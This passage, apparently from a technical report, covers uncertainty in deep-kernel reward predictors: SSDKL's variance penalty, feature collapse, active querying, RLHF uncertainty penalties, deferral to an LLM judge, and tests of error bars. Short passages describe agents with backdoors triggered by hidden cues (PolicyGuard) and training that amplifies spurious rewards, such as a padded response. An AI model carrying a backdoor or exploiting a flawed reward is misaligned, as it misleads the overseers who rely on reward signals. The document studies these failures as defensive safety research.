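Few teams have scores from many related tasks, but most have plenty of episodes that nobody has scored. Ordinary DKL doesn't train on these because the marginal likelihood depends only on labeled episodes. *Semi-supervised Deep Kernel Learning* (Jean, Xie and Ermon, 2018) proposed SSDKL, which trains the network to reduce the GP's predicted variance on unlabeled inputs. The method suits the busy expert's situation, with few labels and many unlabeled inputs, and it modestly improved accuracy in most tests. But it lowers the same variance that should flag an episode like the one with the broken vase.

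### The variance penalty

With n labeled and m unlabeled episodes, SSDKL minimises

loss = −(1/n) log p(y) + (α/m) Σⱼ Var(f(xⱼ))

The first term is the usual negative log marginal likelihood, divided by the number of labels. The second term is the average epistemic variance over the unlabeled episodes, and α sets its weight. Each training step uses all the labels, but it can use a minibatch of the unlabeled episodes because the second term is a sum over them.

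For a given kernel, an unlabeled episode's predicted variance depends only on where its features lie relative to those of the labeled episodes. The network can therefore reduce the penalty by moving unlabeled features towards labeled ones. Jean and colleagues describe the labeled examples as supports around which the unlabeled ones cluster. They argue that the penalty reduces overfitting because it discourages features that fit the labels but leave the unlabeled inputs isolated. On one dataset with 100 labels, ordinary DKL mixed high and low outputs in feature space, while SSDKL with 1,000 unlabeled examples separated them better.

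They prove that minimising this loss is equivalent to Bayesian inference with an added preference for low variance on the unlabeled inputs. That preference is still an assumption, and it may be wrong for a particular set of episodes.

Jean and colleagues say the penalty wouldn't help a conventional GP, because a fixed kernel can't change the relative distances between inputs. If the kernel's settings are fixed too, the penalty is just a constant. If they aren't, the penalty can still shrink the signal variance s². Suppose the best s² without the penalty is 1, the noise-to-signal ratio is fixed, and every unlabeled episode is far from the labeled ones. The part of the loss that depends on s² is then

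½ log s² + 1/(2s²) + αs²

This is lowest at an s² of 0.85 for α = 0.1, 0.5 for α = 1 and 0.2 for α = 10, the three values of α that Jean and colleagues tried. At α = 10, every error bar is less than half its former width, but the predicted means are unchanged because they depend only on the correlations and the noise ratio. A deep kernel can shrink its signal variance in the same way, and it can also move the features.

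### Accuracy with 50 to 500 labels

Jean and colleagues tested SSDKL on eight UCI regression datasets. For each, they kept 50 to 500 labels, set aside 1,000 test examples and treated the rest as unlabeled. They used a tenth of the labels to choose α and decide when to stop training, so a run with 100 labels had only ten validation examples. The network had layers of 100, 50, 50 and 2 units, and both SSDKL and ordinary DKL used exact GPs, so the penalty was the only difference between them. The table shows how much SSDKL reduced test RMSE compared with DKL, averaged over ten random splits. Negative numbers mean SSDKL was worse.

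| Labels | Median reduction | Best dataset | Worst dataset | Datasets where SSDKL was worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.24% | 32.41% | −13.92% | 3 of 8 |
| 100 | 4.20% | 7.99% | −22.48% | 3 of 8 |
| 200 | 3.32% | 12.80% | −11.96% | 2 of 8 |
| 300 | 5.81% | 11.33% | −13.93% | 1 of 8 |
| 400 | −0.70% | 15.21% | −5.47% | 5 of 8 |
| 500 | 2.09% | 9.42% | −8.71% | 3 of 8 |

SSDKL caused some large losses that don't show in the medians. At 100 labels, the mean change across the eight datasets is almost zero, because a 22.48% loss on CTslice cancels the gains elsewhere. CTslice has 384 inputs, the most of the eight, and SSDKL made predictions on it worse at 50, 100 and 200 labels but better from 300 upwards. This is discouraging for using SSDKL on recordings of episodes, which have far more inputs and often fewer labels. However, SSDKL helped on Blog, which has 280 inputs, at all of the smaller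 label counts.

Jean and colleagues report a statistically significant difference from DKL on every dataset for at least one number of labels. This is a lenient standard, since they tested six numbers of labels on each dataset.

With 50 labels, two methods that learn no features did slightly better than SSDKL. Label propagation, which spreads labels between nearby inputs, achieved a median reduction of 7.56%, and a pair of nearest-neighbour models that label examples for each other achieved 5.44%. With 100 labels, a plain nearest-neighbour model that ignored the unlabeled data beat SSDKL on three datasets. These simpler methods are worth trying alongside SSDKL when a modeller has only a few dozen scores.

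The satellite task is closer to predicting rewards from video. Jean and colleagues predicted a wealth index for villages in five African countries from satellite images, using 300 labels. They couldn't train a large image network on so few labels, so they took 4,096 ready-made visual features from each image and trained the deep kernel on those. Compared with ridge regression, a linear method, DKL reduced RMSE by a median of 13.8% and SSDKL by 15.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the deep kernel, not the unlabeled images. Relative to DKL, SSDKL's error was 1% to 7% lower in four countries and 2% higher in Uganda.

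Adding a second kernel over village locations raised the median reduction to 17.9%, although it made the predictions worse in Malawi and Tanzania. An agent's episodes might also have useful side information, such as the date or software version, that a modeller could put in a separate kernel.

### One unfamiliar episode

The penalty's effect on the vase episode is easiest to see with one labeled episode. As in the first example, the labeled episode has a centred reward of 1, the signal variance and length scale are 1, and the noise variance is 0.01. The vase episode, whose true reward is −1, is the only unlabeled one, and α is 1, so the penalty equals that episode's predicted variance.

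| Distance from the labeled episode | Penalty | Predicted mean | Standard deviation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.0 standard deviations |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 3.9 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 20 |

The marginal likelihood is the same in every row because it doesn't involve the vase episode. The loss is therefore lowest in the last row, where the error bar is narrowest and the prediction is worst. In ordinary DKL, this kind of feature collapse is a side effect of fitting the labels, but here the objective directly rewards it.

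Training may not get that far. With a squared-exponential kernel, the penalty's slope is 0.73 per length scale at a distance of one length scale but only 0.0007 at three, so training barely moves the features of a very distant episode. Training can also lower the variance by increasing the length scale. A length scale of 3 reduces the vase episode's variance to 0.64 without moving its features. When there are several labels, the marginal likelihood limits how much the length scale increases.

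The vase episode contributes very little to the average predicted variance over thousands of unscored episodes. However, most of the other episodes probably show ordinary rooms, and the network can lower their variance by discarding differences between rooms, which could include whatever distinguishes a room with a broken vase.

The UCI experiments couldn't show this problem because the labeled, unlabeled and test examples all came from the same dataset, so it was reasonable to assume that unlabeled examples belong near labeled ones. Jean and colleagues also tested only on inputs outside the unlabeled training set. A reward predictor would normally train on the same unscored episodes it has to predict, so the penalty would act directly on the error bars that the expert uses for deferral.

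### Missing tests of the error bars

Some narrowing is justified if the predictions improve. A 5.81% reduction in RMSE lowers the average squared error by about 11%, so if the model was well calibrated before, its total variance should also fall by about 11%. Nothing in the loss stops the variance from falling much further. But ordinary DKL is often badly overconfident with few labels, and if the penalty reduces overfitting, it might make the error bars more accurate on familiar inputs. Calibration has to be measured to find out whether the penalty improves or worsens it.

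In the published NIPS reviews of *Semi-supervised Deep Kernel Learning* (2018), one reviewer asked whether minimising the variance would make the model overconfident, and wanted to see what happened in practice. The final paper reports RMSE throughout and does not test calibration or how the model handles unfamiliar inputs.

Mallick and colleagues added the same penalty to their method, which uses ten settings of the weights, and got a lower RMSE than SSDKL on both datasets in their main comparison. They measured test log likelihood only for the versions trained without unlabeled data, so the good scores described earlier don't measure the penalty's effect. They also prove that, without noise, an episode's variance is the squared distance between its embedding and the space spanned by the labeled embeddings. An episode can therefore have a low variance without being close to any labeled episode,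 if a combination of the labeled embeddings reproduces its own.

Their averaged kernel may add another problem, because its prior variance shrinks when the ten networks map the same episode to different points. Training can then lower the penalty by making the networks disagree, as well as by merging episodes.

The most recent comparison also leaves out the error bars. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Regression with Heteroscedastic Pseudo-Labels*, ran SSDKL on two sets of face photographs labelled with age and one set of sentence pairs labelled by similarity. The table compares its error with that of a network trained only on the labeled examples. The errors are in years for the faces and in squared units for the sentences:

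| Dataset | Share labeled | Labels only | SSDKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 5% | 6.14 | 5.86 |
| UTKFace | 20% | 5.28 | 5.17 |
| IMDB-WIKI faces | 5% | 10.17 | 10.12 |
| IMDB-WIKI faces | 20% | 8.65 | 9.06 |
| Sentence pairs | 5% | 1.75 | 1.61 |
| Sentence pairs | 20% | 1.33 | 1.21 |

With 20% of the sentence pairs labeled, SSDKL was the best of the nine semi-supervised methods. On the larger face dataset, it did worse than training without unlabeled data when 10% or more of the faces were labeled. SSDKL can still be competitive on accuracy, though this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the GP.

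### Pseudo-labels with their own uncertainty

Sun and colleagues use unlabeled data differently. Their model predicts a label for each unlabeled example, called a pseudo-label, and then trains on it. An incorrect pseudo-label ŷ would reinforce the model's own mistake, so a small second network gives each one a variance σ². The loss for that example is

(ŷ − f(x))² / σ² + log σ²

A large σ² reduces the pseudo-label's weight in the loss, but the second term penalizes large values of σ². Sun and colleagues tested this loss on IMDB-WIKI with 5% of the labels. The error was 9.51 years with σ² fixed at 1, and rose to 9.91 when they trained both networks together on the loss. They attribute the increase to the model ignoring difficult examples whose pseudo-labels were right. The error fell to 9.18 when they instead trained the second network to reduce the main model's error on a separate batch of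 *labeled* examples.

This loss doesn't reward low variance in itself, but it still wouldn't flag the vase episode. The second network receives only the pseudo-label and the model's current prediction. If the model confuses the vase episode with a clean room, both inputs and the resulting σ² will look like those for a clean room. *High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization via Semi-Supervised Learning with Optimized Unlabeled Data Sampling* (2023) passes the uncertainty of pseudo-labels to a GP that trains on them. This method would have the same weakness if the model producing the pseudo-labels were overconfident.

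Unfamiliar examples in the unlabeled pool can also reduce accuracy. *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that semi-supervised classifiers sometimes do worse than supervised ones when the pool includes classes missing from the labeled data. An agent's unscored episodes may well contain kinds of failure that the scored ones don't.

### Reconstruction and self-supervised pretraining

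A network can also learn from unlabeled episodes by reconstructing them. Its features then have to keep information that isn't needed to predict the scores, which might include the broken vase. Salakhutdinov and Hinton's original deep kernel was first trained this way, and it predicted face angles well with 100 labels.

Later evidence is less encouraging. Charpentier and colleagues added a reconstruction term to DUE's training and found that it didn't prevent feature collapse. On a toy problem, features that didn't help to separate the classes could still collapse completely. The term also didn't improve the detection of unfamiliar images. It helped models trained on ordinary handwritten digits to classify coloured ones, but there was no similar gain on more complex images. A network could also leave out a vase that covers 1% of the frame, because this would barely raise the average reconstruction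 error.

In Jean and colleagues' experiments with 100 labels, an ordinary network that took an autoencoder's features as input had a median error at least 21% higher than DKL's. The autoencoder's column and another method's seem to be swapped between the paper's main and appendix tables, so the true figure may be 48%. The network model had no GP, so its higher error may not be due entirely to the features.

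In *Incorporating Unlabelled Data into Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), Sharma, Rainforth and colleagues use contrastive learning, which has nearly the opposite effect to the variance penalty. They make two altered copies of each image in an unlabeled batch, for example by cropping, and train the network to identify which copies come from the same original. This pulls the two copies together in feature space and pushes different images apart. They then usually freeze the network and fit a Bayesian classifier on top. They report better predictions than conventional Bayesian neural networks, especially with few labels.

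The choice of alterations can supply information that the scores lack. If the modeller changes the carpet's colour between copies, the network learns to ignore that colour. But cropping the frames may leave the broken vase in only one copy, which teaches the network to ignore the vase too. Sharma and colleagues worked on image classification, so the effect on numerical rewards is untested.

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) applies self-supervised pretraining to reward learning itself, in Atari games. Its method, Bayesian REX, learns from pairwise rankings of demonstrations. Because features trained on a few rankings might overfit and miss what matters to the reward, the method also trains them on four tasks that need no labels:

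- predicting the action that led from one state to the next
- predicting the next state from the current state and action
- predicting how much time separates two states
- reconstructing the state

Bayesian REX then freezes the features, treats the reward as a weighted sum of them, and samples the weights from their posterior. With 66 rankings, drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop.

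The four tasks used only the demonstrations, but a modeller could run them on every unscored episode. Predicting the next frame after a robot knocks over a vase requires some representation of the broken pieces. If the features include that representation and no scored episode contains a breakage, the scores don't determine its weight, so the posterior can give the vase episode a wide error bar.

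The amount of pretraining data also matters. Charpentier and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet helped DUE greatly, but pretraining on a tenth of CIFAR-100 lowered its score for detecting unfamiliar images from 80 to 72 and its accuracy from 72% to 64%. They pretrained with class labels, so this is only indirect evidence about self-supervised training, but it suggests that a team with few unscored episodes should start from a network already trained on much more data.

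## Using and testing the uncertainty of a reward predictor

The error bars of a reward predictor can guide three decisions: which episodes the expert should score next, how far to lower a doubtful reward, and which cases to defer to the expert or a stronger judge. False confidence damages all three. If the network gives the vase episode the same features as a clean room, the episode's error bar is narrow, so the expert never scores it, its predicted reward stays high, and nobody reviews it.

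A reward predictor's errors do more damage when an agent learns from the predicted rewards. Episodes whose predicted reward is wrongly high may be rare at first, but training makes behaviour with a high predicted reward more common, whether or not the prediction is correct.

### Choosing which episodes to score

The simplest rule is to ask the expert to score the episode whose predicted reward has the widest error bar. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) argues that this wastes the expert's time, because some uncertainty doesn't affect what the agent should do. In the paper's example, a robot collects food and can ask a person to rate a cherry, a pear, an apple and corn. Only two routes could plausibly be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs only the ratings of the apple and the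 corn to choose between them.

Their method models the reward of each state as a GP. A policy's expected return is then the sum of these rewards, weighted by how often the policy visits each state. Each round goes as follows:

1. Sample several reward functions from the GP and find a good policy for each.
2. Pick the two policies whose difference in return has the largest variance.
3. Pick the query that would reduce this variance the most, and put it to the expert.
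4. Update the GP with the answer.

Step 3 doesn't require guessing the answer, because a GP's variance doesn't depend on the scores. The query can be a single state or a whole episode, since an episode's return is a weighted sum of state rewards and the updated model is still a GP. Lindner and colleagues report that their method performs as well as or better than earlier methods with far fewer queries.

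The method would also ignore a red carpet that every policy crosses equally often, because its reward cancels out of the difference. But a collapsed kernel makes it ignore the vase too. Suppose two policies differ only in that one ends in a clean room with the vase intact and the other in a clean room with the vase broken. The variance of the difference between the two rewards is

Var(r₁ − r₂) = Var(r₁) + Var(r₂) − 2 Cov(r₁, r₂)

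If the network gives both rooms the same features, the covariance equals each variance and the result is zero, even before the expert has scored anything. Step 2 would rank this pair of policies last. Step 1 fails as well, because every sampled reward function gives both rooms the same reward, so a candidate policy gains no extra reward by avoiding the vase.

*Policy Gradient with Kernel Quadrature*, by Hayakawa and Morimura (2023), uses a kernel trained by DKL to choose whole episodes. They had in mind tasks where rewards are expensive, such as a fluid simulation that takes about 1.1 hours per episode. In each round the agent produces 64 episodes, and the method picks 8 to score and gives each a weight, so that the weighted average stands in for the average over all 64. The similarity of two episodes e and e′ comes from comparing every step of one with every step of the other:

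K(e, e′) = Σₜ Σᵤ γᵗ⁺ᵘ k(zₜ, z′ᵤ)

Here zₜ is the state and action at step t, k is the deep kernel, and γ is slightly below 1, so later steps count for less. The GP gives the expected squared error of any weighted selection before anyone has scored it, and the method searches for a selection with a small expected error.

On four simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way usually learned faster than agents that used 8 ordinary episodes per round, but slower than agents that had all 64 scored. A second version predicts the reward of all 64 episodes and uses the 8 scored ones to correct the predictions. It did better than the first in most cases.

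Suppose that 16 of the 64 episodes include a broken vase and have a reward of −1, while the other 48 have a reward of 1, so the true average is 0.5. If the kernel treats all 64 as identical, the GP predicts no error for any selection, even eight clean episodes that give an estimated average of 1. But a random selection of eight would include at least one broken vase about 91% of the time, and scoring that episode would give the next round of training evidence for separating the two kinds. Collapse may therefore do less harm here than in deferral, where the expert sees only the episodes with wide error bars.

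Hayakawa and Morimura report learning curves but don't test the GP's variance. They also have many more labels than an expert could supply, because the simulator gives a reward at every step and eight episodes can contain 8,000 rewards. They train the kernel on minibatches.

### Lowering uncertain rewards

A team that trains an agent on predicted rewards can also subtract a penalty for uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives how large this penalty should be. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way to train a language model on people's preferences. It typically maximises the reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy, to keep the agent close to its starting behaviour.

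Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary who replaces the predicted reward distribution p with a worse one, Q, but pays β times the divergence of Q from p. The adversary's best choice multiplies p by exp(−r/β), which shifts probability towards low rewards. The resulting effective reward is

−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

For a Gaussian prediction with mean μ and variance σ², this equals μ − σ²/(2β). With an ensemble of reward models, a very large β gives the ensemble's mean and a β near zero gives its lowest prediction, so the formula covers several rules that researchers already used. The formula is cautious because its derivation includes an adversary. Averaging over the uncertain reward without an adversary gives μ + σ²/(2β), which favours uncertain episodes.

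Hahami and colleagues point out that the penalty helps only if the variance is accurate. The next table shows the penalty applied to the vase episode, using the means and variances from the earlier example of a fifth episode. The true reward is −1.

| β | Effective reward, vase merged with clean rooms | Effective reward, vase kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | −0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | −2.49 |

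A stronger penalty hardly changes the merged episode. Lowering the episode to −1 would require a β of about 0.0006, which would also lower every ordinary clean room to −1.

The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each episode by exp(effective reward/β). Suppose the robot starts out leaving the room clean 50% of the time, leaving it dirty 49% of the time, and cleaning it but breaking a vase 1% of the time. With β at 0.5, training cuts the share of broken vases to 0.1% if the features distinguish these episodes from careful cleaning, but raises it to 1.9% if they don't. In the second case, the robot still has no reason to prefer breaking vases, because the predictor gives both kinds of clean room the same score. But if careless cleaning also left the floor slightly cleaner and raised the predicted reward by 0.2, the share would reach about 13% with β at 0.1.

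Hahami and colleagues present theory without experiments. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related method, UARM, which gives uncertain rewards less influence instead of lowering them. UARM modifies GRPO, a training method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. In the paper's example of four responses, a padded, repetitive one gets a spurious reward of 20 while a good one gets 8. The average is 9, so GRPO reinforces the padded response (advantage 1.66) and discourages the good one (−0.15).

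UARM multiplies each advantage by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of this reward)

where the noise variance comes from the width of the response's prediction interval. A wide interval reduces the padded response's advantage to almost nothing. However, the method still uses the plain average of 9, so the good response stays below average and training still discourages it. A collapsed response with a narrow interval would keep its full influence. Pan and colleagues' experiments test the reward model's predictions but don't train a language model with these weights, so the effect on training is unknown.

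### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

In the treatment-effect experiment, deferring the infants with the most uncertain predictions removed most of DUE's large errors. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested deferral on rewards for language models. A fast reward model compares two responses to a prompt and passes uncertain comparisons to DeepSeek-R1, a much slower language model that reasons at length before judging.

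They predict differences in reward because preferences don't determine the rewards themselves. The usual model of preferences sets the probability that response 1 beats response 2 to

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Adding the same amount to every reward for one prompt changes no probability, so two models can disagree widely about rewards while agreeing on every preference. The difference is well defined, and so is its uncertainty. An expert's numerical scores don't have this ambiguity, so a model trained on scored episodes can predict rewards directly.

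#### The preference model and its uncertainty

Xu and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, and gave it the prompt and both responses as one text. The last hidden state, a vector h of 4,096 numbers, goes into an SNGP output layer with 4,096 random features φ(h). The predicted difference is g = φ(h)ᵀb, where b holds the output weights.

They trained all the weights except the fixed random ones on a classification loss for two passes over 6,766 labeled pairs. Each pair appeared in both orders so that the model wouldn't learn to favour the first response. They then froze the network and made a third pass to compute the covariance Σ of the output weights using SNGP's formula for classification, in which they multiplied the identity matrix by 0.001.

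The uncertainty of a new pair is

u = √(1 + 10 φᵀΣφ)

The model divides g by u, which moves the predicted probability towards one half without changing the predicted winner. A value of u near 1 means the training data determine the prediction well. When u exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 judges the pair instead.

The new output layer reduced accuracy only slightly. On RewardBench, a test set of 2,985 pairs, the model averaged 87.3%, compared with 87.7% for the same network with an ordinary output layer. On RM-Bench, which often pairs a well-styled response with a more correct one, the figures were 68.0% and 68.7%.

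#### Accuracy at equal numbers of calls

The main experiment compared routing by uncertainty with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1. The table shows accuracy averaged over each benchmark's sections:

| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
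| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

Sending every pair to the judge gave 92.3% on RewardBench and 88.1% on RM-Bench. On RewardBench, with 42.5% of the calls, routing by uncertainty achieved 86% of the possible improvement and random routing achieved 36%. On RM-Bench, with 44.1% of the calls, routing by uncertainty achieved 69% and random routing achieved 45%.

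The judge took longer on the uncertain pairs, which suggests that they were harder, so equal numbers of calls don't mean equal running time. But routing by uncertainty was also more accurate than random routing when running times were about equal. On RewardBench, it reached 90.6% in 540 seconds, while random routing reached 89.1% in 541 seconds.

These results show that the uncertainty is useful, but it correlates only weakly with accuracy. A conference poster by Xu and colleagues reports correlations of −0.21 on RewardBench and −0.23 on RM-Bench. Some of the benefit of routing by uncertainty may also come from recognising the subject. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 95.7% of RM-Bench's mathematics pairs and the preference model on 59.5%, so a router that sent more mathematics to DeepSeek-R1 would also beat random routing.

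In the hardest part of RM-Bench, where style conflicts most strongly with content, the preference model was right only 44.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Sending uncertain pairs to the judge raised accuracy to 65.3% at the highest number of calls, while sending every pair would have raised it to 78.9%. The model was therefore confident about many pairs that it got wrong and the judge would have got right.

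#### Effects on the trained language model

Xu and colleagues then used the router to train a language model on 19,456 prompts. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, and each response's training signal was its average predicted advantage over the other three. They replaced the uncertain comparisons with DeepSeek-R1's verdicts, which counted as a difference of 2, 0 or −2.

The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 (corrected for length) and a score out of ten on MT-Bench. The numbers of calls match only approximately because each language model produced different responses during training.

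| Routing | Share sent to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| Uncertainty | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.65 |
| Random | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.7% | 7.71 |
| Uncertainty | 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.63 |
| Random | 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.1% | 7.41 |
| Uncertainty | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
| Random | 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

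Routing by uncertainty did better in eight of the nine comparisons, but the differences are small. The confidence intervals on Arena-Hard are about two points either way, so they overlap in every case. On MT-Bench, random routing with the fewest calls tied for the best score. The evidence that routing by uncertainty improves the reward predictor's judgments is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it improves the final language model.

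#### The DKL failure this avoids

Training on a classification loss avoids the problem with DKL's objective. The loss has no log determinant and can't go below zero, so the network can't keep lowering it by merging examples while the noise shrinks. The covariance is computed afterwards, with the network frozen, so training can't adjust the features to make it smaller.

Feature collapse is still possible, because the network can discard anything that didn't affect the preferences in the training data. Xu and colleagues applied spectral normalisation only to the linear layer in the last block of the language model, which leaves the rest of the network unconstrained. Like other SNGP models, theirs also uses a single set of network weights.

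The uncertainties are small enough to cause some concern. With these settings, a pair whose features had nothing in common with the training data could have a u of about 100, but fewer than 2% of RewardBench pairs exceeded 1.45. This may be because the benchmark pairs resemble the training pairs. But there were also about 13,500 training examples for only 4,096 output weights, and van Amersfoort and colleagues found that this kind of approximation loses its uncertainty far from the data once there are enough labels to determine the weights.

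### Deep kernels that predict an episode's final reward

Two studies come closer to DKL on whole episodes. One is *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which uses a GP with a specialised kernel to explain which steps of a game decide its final result, and trains it on a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. Its reported experiments, on Atari games and simulated robots, examine how faithful the explanations are and how people can use them, for example to find weaknesses in an agent.

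Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, adapted the model and did test its variance, but to detect agents with a backdoor, which behave normally until a hidden trigger appears and then fail by design. A recurrent network processes each episode step by step. One GP component models similarities between steps and another between whole episodes, and together they predict the final reward. Guo and Huang trained this model on 20,000 episodes of normal behaviour and treated high variance as a sign that the trigger had appeared.

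The recurrent network needs a complete episode, so they joined the steps seen so far to the endings of recorded normal episodes. They computed the variance at the current step for each combination and averaged the middle half of the results. Over seven games, the variance separated triggered steps from normal ones with an average AUROC of 0.856 for triggers drawn into the image and 0.859 for triggers performed by an opponent. The test agents were different from those that supplied the training episodes.

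This result is encouraging because the deep kernel's variance rose for behaviour absent from its training data. But the kernel was trained on hundreds of times as many episodes as an expert could score. The backdoored agents also often failed abruptly, and an abrupt failure is easier to notice than a missing vase. Guo and Huang didn't check whether the variance was higher where the reward predictions were wrong.

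*RewardUQ* (2026) compares uncertainty methods for language-model rewards more systematically. It tests two kinds of ensemble, dropout, and a Bayesian linear layer on frozen features, but not DKL or SNGP. No method was consistently best, and the starting network mattered more than the choice of method. The methods that kept the network frozen did much better when it had already been trained to predict rewards from other preference data.

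None of these studies trained a deep kernel on a few dozen episode scores and then measured its confidence on unfamiliar behaviour. The evidence for overconfidence comes from regression and image tasks. It is reasonable to expect the same problem in reward prediction, because the objective is the same and labels are also scarce, but good pretrained features could make it milder and long recordings could make it worse. A team that wants to rely on the predictor's error bars has to test them on its own episodes.

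### Tests for false confidence

#### Holding out whole behaviours

A random split puts few unfamiliar episodes in the test set, so it is better to hold out for testing every episode from one policy, or every episode that shows one kind of behaviour. With thirty scores from five policies, the modeller can train on four policies, test on the fifth, and repeat until each policy has been held out once.

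To test the predictor's uncertainty, we can divide the prediction error for each held-out episode by the standard deviation (including the scoring noise) and square the result. These squares should average about 1. In the earlier example, the vase episode's error was 23 standard deviations, so one such episode among thirty would raise the average to about 19. But the average can't reveal a failure that none of the held-out policies produced.

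#### Comparing refits from several seeds

On Ober and colleagues' toy problem, different random starts gave visibly different fits. A modeller can therefore test the error bars by training the same model five or ten times from different random starts and comparing the predictions for each unscored episode. If the predictions differ by much more than the error bars, the error bars leave out a large part of the uncertainty.

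Comparing which episodes each refit would defer also helps. If two refits each select their 100 most uncertain episodes out of 1,000, about 10 would overlap by chance. If the actual overlap is not much larger, the choice of episodes to defer depends mainly on the random start.

Agreement among the refits is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they all share the same labels and perhaps the same pretrained network. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier work which found that reward models in an ensemble can fail in the same ways. They also note that a variance estimated from five models has a typical error of about 71%, so five refits can reveal a large disagreement but can't measure it precisely.

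#### Plotting error against the fraction deferred

The most direct test of deferral is to sort the held-out episodes by uncertainty, remove the most uncertain ones step by step, and plot the error on those that remain. Suppose that 90 of 100 episodes have an error of 0.3 and the other 10 have an error of 2. The table shows the RMSE of the remaining episodes in three cases:

| Fraction deferred | Large errors have the widest error bars | Error bars unrelated to errors | Large errors have the narrowest error bars |
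|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.69 | 1.43 |

A rising curve is a clear sign of false confidence, because the expert is reviewing the good predictions and leaving the bad ones. A flat curve means deferring random episodes would work just as well.

Pan and colleagues report one point on this curve, the mean squared error on the most certain half of the test examples, for three sets of rated responses:

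| Dataset | Ordinary model, random half | Ensemble, most certain half | UARM, most certain half |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.611 | 0.433 | 0.387 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.481 | 0.473 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.173 | 0.110 | 0.013 |

UARM had the lowest error of all the methods tested. But a model can achieve a low error here either by making better predictions overall or by assigning lower uncertainty to its better predictions. Separating these effects requires comparing each model's error on the most certain half of its predictions with its error on a random half.

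#### Inserting known unfamiliar episodes

A modeller can also create failures on purpose, for example by letting the robot knock over a few vases or by taking recordings from a different task, and mix them with ordinary unscored episodes. This takes none of the expert's time, because whoever staged the episodes already knows that they are unfamiliar. The predictor passes if the staged episodes have some of the widest error bars, which AUROC can measure. The set should also include harmless novelties such as a red carpet. If the predictor flags only those, it is probably responding to how much of the picture has changed.

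The staged episodes have to stay out of training, including any training on unlabeled data, since a variance penalty would narrow the error bars that the test is meant to check. Even if twenty staged episodes all get wide error bars, the predictor could still miss as many as 14% of episodes of that kind, because a predictor with that miss rate would get all twenty right about 5% of the time.

Staging only works for failures that somebody has thought of. To find others, the expert has to score randomly chosen episodes with narrow error bars. If a failure affects only one in a hundred of these episodes, thirty random checks have a 26% chance of including an affected episode, and a 95% chance takes about 300. All these tests need repeating as the agent learns, because its new behaviour may differ from anything in the earlier tests.

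### Conformal recalibration

If the tests show that the error bars are too narrow overall, conformal prediction can widen them. It uses a separate set of scored episodes, the calibration set, to find how wide the intervals have to be. For a GP, the simplest version works as follows:

1. Train the model without the n calibration episodes.
2. For each calibration episode, divide the size of the prediction error by the predicted standard deviation.
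3. Sort the results and take the one in position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where α is the share of intervals that may miss (0.1 for 90% coverage) and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. Make every new interval extend this many standard deviations to each side of the mean.

Suppose nine calibration errors, in standard deviations, are 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.9, 2.2, 2.8 and 4.1. For 90% coverage, we use the error at position 0.9 × (9 + 1) = 9 in this ordered list, so new intervals extend 4.1 standard deviations each way. An uncorrected 90% Gaussian interval would extend 1.64, so the correction makes the intervals two and a half times as wide.

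A calibration set needs at least nine episodes for 90% coverage. With eight, the formula requires the ninth-smallest of eight values, which does not exist, so only an infinitely wide interval carries the guarantee. Coverage of 95% needs at least nineteen episodes. A team with thirty scores must therefore set aside nearly a third of them for 90% coverage, or almost two thirds for 95%.

A calibration set of nine also gives an unreliable result, because the interval width depends entirely on the largest error. The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets, and any one set of nine has a 13% chance (0.8⁹) of producing intervals that cover less than 80% of new scores.

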